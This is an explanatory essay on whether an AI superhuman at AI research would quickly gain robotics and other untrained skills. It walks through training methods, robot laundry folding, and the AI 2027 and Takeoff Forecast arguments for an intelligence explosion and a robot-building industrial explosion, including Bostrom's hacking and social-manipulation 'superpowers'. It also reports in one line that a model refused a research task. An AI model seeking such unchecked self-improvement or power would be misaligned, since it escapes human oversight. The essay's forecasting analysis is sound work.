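# Whether superhuman skill at AI research can lead to skill in robotics and other untrained domains

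## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI research is the work of making better AI systems. It includes choosing experiments, writing and running the code for them, interpreting the results, and preparing the data and tasks that models train on. The leading AI companies already use their own models for part of this work, and some forecasters expect a model to surpass every human researcher at AI research. Such a model might still lack abilities that most people have, such as folding a shirt. The question is how soon it could fold one, or build something that could.

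*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts disagreed on this question. Some participants thought it obvious that a system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected such a system to fall far short unless developers also paid to gather data and adapt it to each new field.

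Folding a shirt stands for any skill the model lacks, since machines can already fold clothes. The US company Sunday makes a home robot called Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports 785 attempts to fold garments in homes new to the robot. Of these, 99.1% succeeded, and a successful fold took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, Memo handled 1,860 garments in 20 households in the autumn of 2026, and nobody steered it remotely for 99.8% of the working time. But Sunday's engineers trained Memo's control network for this kind of work. The harder case is a model that was trained to do research but not to fold laundry.

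Superhuman performance means doing better than the best human specialists, and anyone claiming it has to specify the measure. For example, the French start-up Gobano Robotics ran a towel-folding robot through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) puts its success rate at 99.5% and its throughput at 68% of a human worker's, so the robot could probably work longer than any employee but would fold fewer towels in an hour.

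Models' abilities are just as uneven within AI research. Clark's *Automating AI Research* describes a test in which models speed up the training code of a small language model. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast; in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. In another test, models fine-tune small models to do well on benchmarks. The best systems that month scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had produced. To be superhuman at AI research as a whole, a model would have to beat humans on both tests and in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.

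### Domains and degrees of training

A domain is a family of tasks that share materials, methods and a standard of success, such as mathematics, coding or robot manipulation. An untrained domain is one in which a model has had no targeted training, though its general training data may describe it. Performance across domains is often jagged, meaning that a model is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that leading systems had achieved gold-medal results in mathematics competitions, but that general-purpose AI could not yet do housework through a robot.

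"Untrained" covers a wide range of cases. A domain may be missing from the data altogether, such as handling a new fabric that nobody has written about. The model then has only its knowledge of similar fabrics to go on. Other domains are described in the data, but the model has never practiced them. For example, a model that has read the many written instructions for folding shirts can list the steps in order without ever having folded one with a gripper. In coding, models have had practice as well as description, because they write programs during training and are corrected based on whether the programs run or fail.

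Video falls between reading and practice. Footage of someone folding a shirt shows what the cloth does, but not the motor commands a particular robot arm would need to fold it. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) therefore separates its data into a small set of demonstrations with action labels and a much larger set of video without them.

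Even a practised skill can fail in an unfamiliar setting. When the company Sunday trained its network on folding without broad pretraining, the network succeeded in 96% of trials in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. Success in unfamiliar settings rose to 90% with about an eighth of the company's pretraining data and to 100% with all of it. Each figure comes from 50 trials. Sunday then showed four copies of the fully pretrained network one demonstration each of a new folding technique, and every copy reproduced its technique on a garment it had not seen before. So a new fold was untrained for that network in a much weaker sense than it would be for a model that had only read about shirts. Sunday uses the term adaptation cost for the extra data, demonstrations or engineering that a new setting requires. This is a more informative measure of how far a domain lies from a model's training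 than a yes-or-no answer to whether the model was trained in it.

### How language models acquire skills

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. With text, it usually has to predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to reduce the error. The network picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning because these help it predict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

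Post-training then refines the result. Developers may fine-tune the model on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Earlier versions of this for language models relied on a second network that estimated how much people would like an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a function that checks whether the answer is correct, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training looks for the model that maximises the average of

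v(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

Here x is the task and y is the model's answer. The checking function v gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 in *Tulu 3*) and zero for a wrong one. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from the version at the start of this stage, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a variant of trial-and-error training that compares attempts with one another. The model tried each question 16 times. A program checked final answers in mathematics against known ones and ran competition code against test cases. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Correct attempts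 then score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the model can learn nothing from correctness. In an untrained domain, trial and error therefore cannot begin until some attempts succeed or somebody devises a reward for partial success.

This training raised the model's accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek-AI added other kinds of training to fix this.

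Mathematics and coding suit the method because answers can be checked quickly, exactly and with little computation, and because all the work happens inside a computer, where a developer can repeat it millions of times. Parts of AI research share these properties. Clark gives the example of kernels, the code that maps a model's calculations onto a chip, where it is easy to verify that a new version is correct and faster. Many tasks have no such test. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that ordinary instruction-following has no single reference answer that settles whether a response is good. Even where a test exists, it gives the training algorithm little information. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the signal shows that an attempt failed but not where it went wrong.

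A folded shirt can be checked, but checking it takes human labor. Sunday had one trained annotator grade each attempt and a second review the grade. A fold lost a star if, for example, a sleeve stuck out by more than two inches.

### How robots learn to move

A robot policy is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. The oldest way to make one is to write it by hand. In the "pick and place" method for folding cloth, software finds a point on the cloth, such as a shirt's left sleeve, and the gripper carries it to another point along a preset path. According to Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, this works badly because a shirt lands in a different heap each time and cloth crumples as it is moved. In a 2024 experiment on folding a rectangular cloth in half, pick and place scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap. A system that watched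 the cloth and corrected its path as it went scored 0.83.

Most current robot policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, or performs it wearing sensors, and a network learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement from camera images. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that this trains the policy to match the demonstrator, whether or not the task succeeds. Only reinforcement learning includes success in the objective. A policy trained by imitation also has no example of how to recover when it drifts into a position no demonstrator was ever in, so its errors compound.

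Trial and error on real robots is slow and can break things, so developers often move it into a simulator, a program that models the robot, the objects and the physics. A simulator can run many attempts at once and score them, because it holds the exact position of everything in the scene. Cloth is hard to simulate, and a common method, which treats it as a grid of small masses joined by springs, misses much of how real fabric behaves. Because of such inaccuracies, skills learned in a simulator work less well on a physical robot, a loss called the simulation-to-reality gap. Developers can narrow this gap with further work on the real robot. The garment-folding policy in *Learning to Fold* (2026) placed first among 62 teams in the simulated round of a competition, and second in the round with real robots after extra work on aligning the cameras and collecting corrections from people.

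The newest approach is the vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a network pretrained on images and text. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes two well-known examples. OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into small steps and predicts them much as a language model predicts the next word. π0 adds a separate component that produces short runs of continuous movement. The pretrained network may already be able to tell a sleeve from a collar, but the robot still has to learn the movements from demonstrations.

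Those demonstrations are scarce. Developers could gather trillions of words that people had already written on the web, but there was no comparable record of gripper commands. The largest pooled robot datasets hold about a million episodes, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. Companies are now producing the data themselves. Digitec reports that the robotics company Generalist has recorded more than half a million hours of manual work by people wearing sensor-equipped grippers.

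Practice is also scarce because physical trials are slow. DeepSeek-AI's training run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At Memo's average of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, one robot would have to fold continuously for more than 23 years to make as many. A large fleet would cut the time, and a policy that starts from good pretraining needs far fewer attempts. But physical trials are still expensive and sometimes dangerous, and according to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), they seldom include the rare events that may matter most.

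### Three routes to a folded shirt

A model that was superhuman at AI research could gain skill in an untrained domain, such as robotics, in more than one way, and how soon it did so would depend on which way it used.

Transfer occurs when training in one domain improves performance in another, with no further training there. For example, developers train a model on code, mathematics and experiments, and it also gets better at judging how cloth will fall and where a gripper should take hold. To test for this, they would give the model the same folding task before and after the research training. If transfer is strong, the model gains robotics skill at the same time as research ability.

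In direct operation, a general-purpose model controls an unfamiliar machine or tool without having practised on it, so it relies less on training and more on reasoning in the moment. Suppose someone connects the model to a two-armed robot to fold a shirt. It reads the manual, studies the camera images, sends a command to lift the left sleeve, sees that the cloth has bunched up, and tries a different grip. This too could begin on the day the model is connected. The result might be one slow fold, and the model might have to work everything out again for the next shirt.

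On the construction route, the model does the research and engineering that gives the skill to another system or to its own successor, and need not handle a shirt itself. It plans the collection of demonstrations, writes the cloth simulator and the training code, trains a policy, studies the failures and trains again. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, says that a robotics developer must supply controllers, data pipelines and trained models for a new application, and considers many of these to be open research problems. Much of that work is AI research, so construction is the natural route for a model that is strongest at AI research. A modest version already exists in purely digital domains. Toner and colleagues describe an employee at a leading AI company who used its internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could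 have made alone.

Building a policy takes time because somebody has to gather data, run the training and test the policy on real cloth. Human engineers have lately needed less time than people in the field expected. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of chores for humanoid robots, with buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt among the hardest. He expected robots to need years to do the chores, but Scientific American reports that they began to do them within months.

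Evidence for one of these routes is not evidence for another. Memo's record shows that skilled engineers can build a folding policy that works in strangers' homes, but it gives no reason to think that a model gets better at folding by practising mathematics. If a language model got an unfamiliar robot to complete one fold, that would be direct operation, and it would leave open whether the model could train a policy good enough for a thousand folds. Likewise, failure on one route does not imply failure on another. Research training might not improve a model's own folding at all, but the model might still build an excellent laundry robot, as the engineers at Sunday did without having to be unusually good at folding shirts.

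## The argument that skill at AI research leads to every other skill

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition excludes a machine that surpasses people only at AI research, so he did not need to explain how skill at one kind of intellectual work leads to skill at another.

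The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered machines with more uneven abilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists several "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. He argues that a system with only one of these, intelligence amplification, could build the others, because it could improve AI systems, including itself. Bostrom also describes three forms of superintelligence: a mind that thinks much faster than a person, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind whose thinking is better in quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarizes his view that the three forms differ in "direct reach", because each is especially good at different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others.

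By the same reasoning, folding a shirt is outside the direct reach of an AI that can only do research, but within its indirect reach if it can build a robot that folds. Indirect reach has no time limit, though. A mind has the same indirect reach whether it needs a week or a century to build the robot, so Bostrom's distinction does not show that the missing skills would come soon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes Good's passage in his 2024 essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He then answers people who doubt that AI will transform the world because robotics is so hard. "We don't need robotics", he writes, to automate AI research. Researchers can do the whole job on a computer, where they read the literature, think of a question, code an experiment, interpret the result and repeat. Some of the field's biggest advances,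 he adds, were simple, such as adding a normalization step to a network. He thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The resulting superintelligent systems would then do research and development in other fields, and "soon they'd solve robotics".

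In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. As Lifland retells it in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, AI systems come close to doing all the coding at a leading company early in 2027. They improve their successors so fast that within about a year the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2028 an "industrial explosion" follows, in which AI systems build robots that build more robots.

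### The argument in four premises

Together these writings suggest an argument with four premises:

1. An AI can master AI research without robotics or broad competence.
2. That mastery feeds on itself, because a better AI researcher can build a better one still.
3. The gains reach other domains through transfer, direct operation or construction.
4. The AI can quickly get whatever data, feedback and equipment those domains still lack.

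The conclusion is that soon after an AI surpasses people at AI research, AI systems will also have the abilities it lacked, including skill in robotics.

If only premises 1 and 2 were true, an AI would become an ever better researcher but might still be unable to fold a shirt. Premise 2 also requires research skill to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find, because otherwise progress won't accelerate. Premise 3 extends the gains beyond AI research, and whether this happens soon, as the conclusion claims, depends heavily on premise 4.

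Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both rely on construction. Bostrom's machine builds the powers it lacks, and Aschenbrenner's superintelligence solves robotics by doing robotics research. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on transfer for cognitive work and on construction for robots. None of them relies mainly on direct operation.

Premises 1 and 3 are in tension. If AI research takes only a few abilities, an AI might master it early, but we could infer little from that about its skill at law or laundry. If AI research takes nearly every ability, an AI that mastered it would have most other skills too, but it would have to be almost fully general first. Erdil and Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI may automate it only after automating most other work.

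Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reply to this argument in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They agree that AI research needs a broad set of abilities, and they count this in favor of transfer. They still expect AI companies to automate AI research early, because the companies have a strong incentive, the data is easy to get, and the work relies on cognitive skills. Their version of premise 1 is therefore weaker than the one in the list, since it allows the AI to lack robotics skill but requires a good deal of cognitive breadth.

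In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would have to beat humans at "basically everything except vision". He then softened this to say that it would probably end up competitive with the best experts across that range. He expected full automation to arrive in all fields at around the same time, leaving aside vision and physical tasks.

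On Greenblatt's view, premise 3 is nearly true by definition for desk work. A follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's*, points out that if a superhuman AI researcher is close to superhuman at everything, then somebody has to create a nearly general system without the help of a superhuman AI researcher. The difficulty is then in reaching the first milestone rather than in extending skill to other domains. Greenblatt's view also doesn't support the robotics part of the conclusion, because he sets aside vision and physical tasks, and folding a shirt involves both.

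### Two reasons to expect the gains to spread

Another commenter on the critique questioned one sentence of the forecast. According to that sentence, many of an AI's skills will transfer once it is extremely good at AI research, so it "won't have to be that much more capable" to handle every domain, especially if it trained in environments designed to teach general skills. The commenter called this step under-argued, given how much depends on it, and was puzzled that people who argue for an imminent intelligence explosion don't discuss it more.

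Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave two reasons in an answer that the follow-up post attributes to "Eli". He wrote that becoming fully superhuman at something that takes long-horizon agency in many different situations seems to require agency skills that would transfer well to other domains. He also wrote that once AIs have superhuman data efficiency, they can very quickly pick up whatever knowledge a new task requires. He agreed that the forecast had not justified the step thoroughly and said that he and his colleagues "didn't get around to it".

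Long-horizon agency is the ability to make progress on a long task with many steps. Someone running a six-month research project has to divide up the time, notice when an approach has failed and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a great engineer and a great scientist may share these habits and differ mainly in what they know. If so, an AI that learned these habits from research could apply them in another field after learning the facts it needed there.

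Lifland gave a further argument for this in the same comments. A coding project that takes a person months may have a clear test at the end, but it has few clear tests along the way. An AI that masters such projects must therefore have learned to judge vague, half-finished work, much as people do in fields where no program can check the answer. He concluded that AI abilities will be less jagged than many people expect. This is a good reply to the worry that models improve only where answers are easy to check, at least for tasks that take months. It applies less to skills that are hard for reasons other than length. Folding a shirt, for example, takes a couple of minutes, but it is hard because the robot must see where the cloth is and move its gripper accordingly.

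So agency skills would help an AI run a project to build a laundry robot, because that project is long, has many steps and goes wrong in unexpected ways. They would help it much less to fold laundry itself. A good planner may know to fold the sleeves before the hem and still not know how far to close the gripper on a thin cotton cuff. For robotics, Lifland's first reason supports construction better than transfer.

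The forecast's own probabilities also give some reason for caution about transfer. Its first step goes from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, two roles within the same company that share tools and much of their knowledge. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or very close to one, and they offer transfer as one possible explanation. They give a 55% chance that the coder's training environments failed to teach the missing skills, so somebody has to build new ones, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem that better environments cannot solve. They therefore give an 85% chance that even this step between similar roles takes additional work. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another can measure transfer more directly.

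Lifland's second reason concerns data efficiency, which is how much a learner learns from each example. It could matter a great deal for robots. At Memo's pace, a learner that needed only a thousandth as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1 would finish its folding practice in about eight and a half days instead of 23 years. The learner would still have to make those attempts, either with a robot on real cloth or in a simulator, but a small laboratory could manage that.

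It is less clear that superhuman data efficiency would come with superhuman research skill. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an update from the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo names two limits of current AI that seem especially plausible to him: data efficiency and continual learning, the ability to keep learning while at work. He thinks human-level data efficiency could be only a few years away but says he does not know. He also doubts that AI research needs either ability to speed up dramatically. Much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied tasks, might automate all or almost all AI research, and learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for low data efficiency.

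If Kokotajlo is right, an AI could surpass people at research while still needing enormous numbers of examples to learn anything new. It would then have to invent data-efficient learning before Lifland's second reason applied. Kokotajlo expects such breakthroughs to start soon after research speeds up. That is plausible, but the second reason is then a prediction about what the AI will discover, so it depends on premise 2. *Takeoff Forecast* also allows that a research scientist may need data-efficient learning even if an engineer does not. In that case, no AI would become a superhuman researcher without it, and Lifland's reason would apply from the start.

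Greenblatt defended the construction route without relying on either reason. The critic had asked whether an AI must be superhuman at creative writing to improve the creative writing of future models. Greenblatt replied that human researchers improve models' writing without being superhuman writers. He thought the same was true of vision, where researchers have plenty of methods that do not require an AI with superhuman sight. He believed that expertise outside machine learning and software is basically never important for building more general AI, except perhaps for getting data from people, and he expected that need to disappear too.

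His point about builders is sound, and the engineers behind Memo are an example. His point about data, that the internet already holds enough text to make an AI superhuman at creative writing, does not apply to robotics, where demonstrations are scarce. According to the critique, fields such as law and business planning may also each need their own methods for generating data and judging answers, probably with help from experts. Lifland replied that the milestones cover whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities, and that data collection "should be treated separately". This matters for premise 4 because it means the forecast's milestones leave out much of what an AI would need to do to learn a physical skill.

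### The forecast's numbers

*Takeoff Forecast* turns the argument into a timetable. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no increase in the computing power for training after that. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the company's human researchers would take to reach it without AI help (the "human-only" years). They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with people alone.

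| Milestone | Definition | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder at 30 times the speed, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
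| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher at the company by twice the gap between the best and the median | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best human professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 |

The forecast measures these gaps as ratios. If the best human researcher gets 3 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher gets 9 times as much as the best human.

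Other domains enter the forecast between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence. The median estimate for this step is 95 human-only years, but the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 along the way. Let p be the share of the work already complete, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the multiplier grows exponentially with p, it equals 250 × 8^p, because 2,000 is 8 times 250. A small slice of the work, dp, then takes 95 × dp / (250 × 8^p) years. Adding up all the slices gives

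time = 95 × (1/250 − 1/2000) / ln 8 ≈ 0.16 years

This is about 58 days, an average speed-up of nearly 600 times, and it agrees with the median that Kokotajlo and Lifland published. Their 80% interval for this step runs from about four days (0.01 years) to more than a century.

The 95 years come from a count of "jumps", where one jump is the distance from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the rest of the way to superintelligence into two parts. The AI must first get further ahead of the best human in the whole field of AI research, which they put at a bit less than one jump. It must then extend that lead to all cognitive tasks, which they put at about half a jump. The document's only support for the half-jump estimate is the sentence about transfer that the commenter questioned. The two parts add up to 1.25 jumps, which Kokotajlo and Lifland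 raised to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research effort.

Their formula converts the half-jump into years of human work. It assumes that each doubling of total research effort raises the AI's skill by a fixed proportion. With their central values, the superhuman AI researcher arrives after 15 years' worth of effort and the superintelligent one after about 34, so a jump multiplies total effort by 2.25. Another three quarters of a jump would take about 28 years of human-only research, and a jump and a quarter would take about 59, so the half-jump for generality adds roughly 31 years. For 1.5 jumps the formula gives about 80 years, while the published 95 is the median of a simulation that also varies the inputs.

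At the average speed-up above, AI researchers would finish those 31 years of work in about 19 days. The forecast therefore assumes that generality takes further work, and it uses transfer only as the reason for thinking that the gap is just half a jump. AI researchers would close the gap by developing better algorithms and training environments for a more general successor.

The estimate of half a jump could be badly wrong without changing the broad conclusion. If generality took five jumps, the same formula would give about 3,500 human-only years, which the multipliers would cut to about six years. That is much longer than two months but still soon by most standards.

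The forecast is more sensitive to work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose one of the 95 years consisted of work that has to run at its ordinary pace, such as collecting a year of recordings from a fleet of robots. The other 94 years would still take about two months, but the whole step would take about 14. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, after which the critique is named. The law is that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole can go.

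Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI that chooses much better experiments needs fewer of them, so a slow activity need not delay the whole process as much as its present share of the work suggests. They also expect synthetic data, which AI systems generate, to relieve the shortage of data from people. The critic later accepted that the milestones, properly understood, already require an AI that is better than people at every research activity that might cause a delay. But according to the follow-up post, even very minor obstacles would prevent a 2,000-fold speed-up unless the AI can find a way around them. Synthetic data may well be enough for many kinds of desk work, but for cloth it would have to come from imperfect simulators.

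The evidence for the multipliers is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, how much faster their company would progress if everyone there were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was about 6 times faster, with research taste accounting for a factor of 3.25. Two gaps of 3.25 multiply to about 10, which takes the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the same reasoning would give a further factor of roughly 18, which they reduced to 8. For the superhuman AI researcher, one of their three methods gave a multiplier of 417, which they set aside because it felt too high and the other two gave 26 and 24.

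In the podcast interview, Lifland calls the human-only years the roughest part and says the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the milestones, and Lifland extrapolated to the rest. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They reasonably defend this by saying there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. But the half-jump is still an informed guess by two forecasters and isn't based on any measurement of how skills spread.

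The last milestone also covers only cognitive tasks. Even if every number in the table were right, the 58 days would end with a system that outdoes people at law, mathematics and management but might not be able to fold a shirt. In the scenario itself, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the industrial explosion begins in 2028.

### Later versions of the forecast

The *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 replaced this method. It simulates how computing power, coding and research taste drive one another, starting from the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It also adds a milestone for general ability, the "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

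The test for the new milestone is whether an AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It would need to be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once with half of the country's computing power for AI, but it would not have to do them all at the same time.

The test lets an AI build skills it lacks on the first day, because it could spend the three months gathering data and training a successor. But the test leaves out nearly all physical work. Some people steer robots remotely for a living, so a few robotics jobs might count, but an AI could fail at all of them and still pass by succeeding at the other 95% of jobs. A top-human-expert-dominating AI might therefore be unable to do simple physical tasks, such as folding a shirt.

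AI Futures Project describes its new model's translation from AI research ability to general ability as "very rough". The model still represents generality as the number of jumps beyond a superhuman AI researcher that an AI needs to match top experts in every field. This number is one of several settings that could stretch the time from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. The new model is much more detailed about how AI improves at research, but it has no better explanation of how that skill spreads to other fields.

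It also predicts slower progress overall, mainly because it estimates that AI's research taste will improve more slowly. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as the older forecast's median. It gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In the interview, he puts the median time from automated coder to top-human-expert-dominating AI at about 1.25 years and to superintelligence at two years. He gives about a one-in-five chance that superintelligence takes more than ten years.

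The group now revises its forecasts every few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has so far advanced at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a good result for such a specific scenario, but it tests only the predictions for the years before the automated coder, which don't depend on premise 3.

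The same update adds a delay that earlier versions left out, the time it takes to train a new AI with the latest software improvements. The revised model simulates the leading AI's training run, which makes very fast progress less likely. Since pretraining alone takes weeks or months, a single run could take up most of the 58 days that the 2025 forecast gives to the whole last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that, after the superhuman coder, developers would mostly continue to train existing systems and seldom start from scratch, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

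Lifland notes in the 2026 update, as he did in December 2025, that the model assumes data progresses at the same pace as algorithms. He says data could in practice hold AI back either more or less than the model assumes, and he guesses that including it would lengthen the forecast a bit, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. That guess concerns the time needed to automate coding, where data is plentiful and programs can check much of the work.

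## Whether AI can improve itself without robots or broad competence

The first two premises are that an AI can master AI research without robotics or broad competence, and that this mastery then lets it improve itself further. The claim about robotics is easier to accept, because AI researchers work on computers, and a technician can replace a failed chip in a data center whether the researcher is a person or an AI. It is less clear whether the work requires broad competence, because that depends on how much of an AI company's work counts as research.

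### The skills AI research takes

There is no standard list of AI research tasks. Researchers at Epoch AI have drafted one that divides a leading company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and they rate how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Much of the work draws on five skills: coding, research taste, running large training jobs, obtaining data, and managing people and suppliers.

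Coding is the narrowest of these skills, and models have had more practice at it than at almost anything else. Research taste is broader because it requires judging, for example, whether a small improvement is real or due to chance. A company starts few large training jobs, so a model cannot learn to run them through millions of attempts, as it can with short programs.

Obtaining data may matter more than inventing algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were small and the study covered only pretraining, so the ratio could be quite different at a leading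 company. Some of this data work is itself coding, such as writing filters that pick good pages out of a web crawl. But when a company needs lawyers or doctors to write and grade training tasks, someone has to find them, negotiate their pay and check the quality of their work.

Managing people and suppliers is the broadest skill of the five. It includes hiring, bargaining for chips and electricity, and deciding which team gets computing time. A company could leave all this to its human staff and still say that an AI does its research, but the research would be slower. If the company's lawyers take two weeks over a data contract, the AI has to wait two weeks for the data, however fast it works.

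### Early or late automation

Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI research is narrow, even leaving aside the hiring and bargaining. They think it requires skilled computer use over long periods, long-term planning and research taste, all harder to automate than pure abstract reasoning. They also point out that automating parts of research in the past, such as calculation, did not make science dramatically faster.

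Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI research would be automated earlier because of incentives, data and the cognitive nature of the work. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill add that AI companies can generate the training data for this work themselves and have direct access to how their own employees work. They don't have that access to chip engineers, who work for other companies and often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice.

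High salaries add to the incentive to automate AI research, because a company saves more by automating the work of a highly paid researcher than that of a lower-paid employee. Failures also matter less in research than in most jobs. A researcher can try ten ideas and keep the one that works, whereas an accountant who got nine out of ten tax returns wrong would lose clients.

These are good reasons to expect companies to try to automate AI research first. They are weaker reasons to expect early success, since a strong incentive does not make a skill easy to learn. But Erdil and Barnett's objection is mainly about full automation. A model that is excellent at coding and experiments could speed up AI research considerably while people supply the other skills. The process described in premise 2 could then begin, though more slowly.

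### Ahead of experts on one test and below standard on another

The best evidence that models already have some research taste comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests taste separately from coding. *TasteVal* gave 20 models eight research tasks, on subjects such as curating pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The tested model then chooses the next experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

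Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts worked with the same coding agent and time limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" on that task was 2.

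Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but dropping that task for everyone barely changes the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including salaries. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, so their speed at reaching good answers has improved much faster than the quality of their answers.

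Staff at Epoch AI gave six models work from their own jobs and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the October 2026 round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but again no model met the employee standard on any task.

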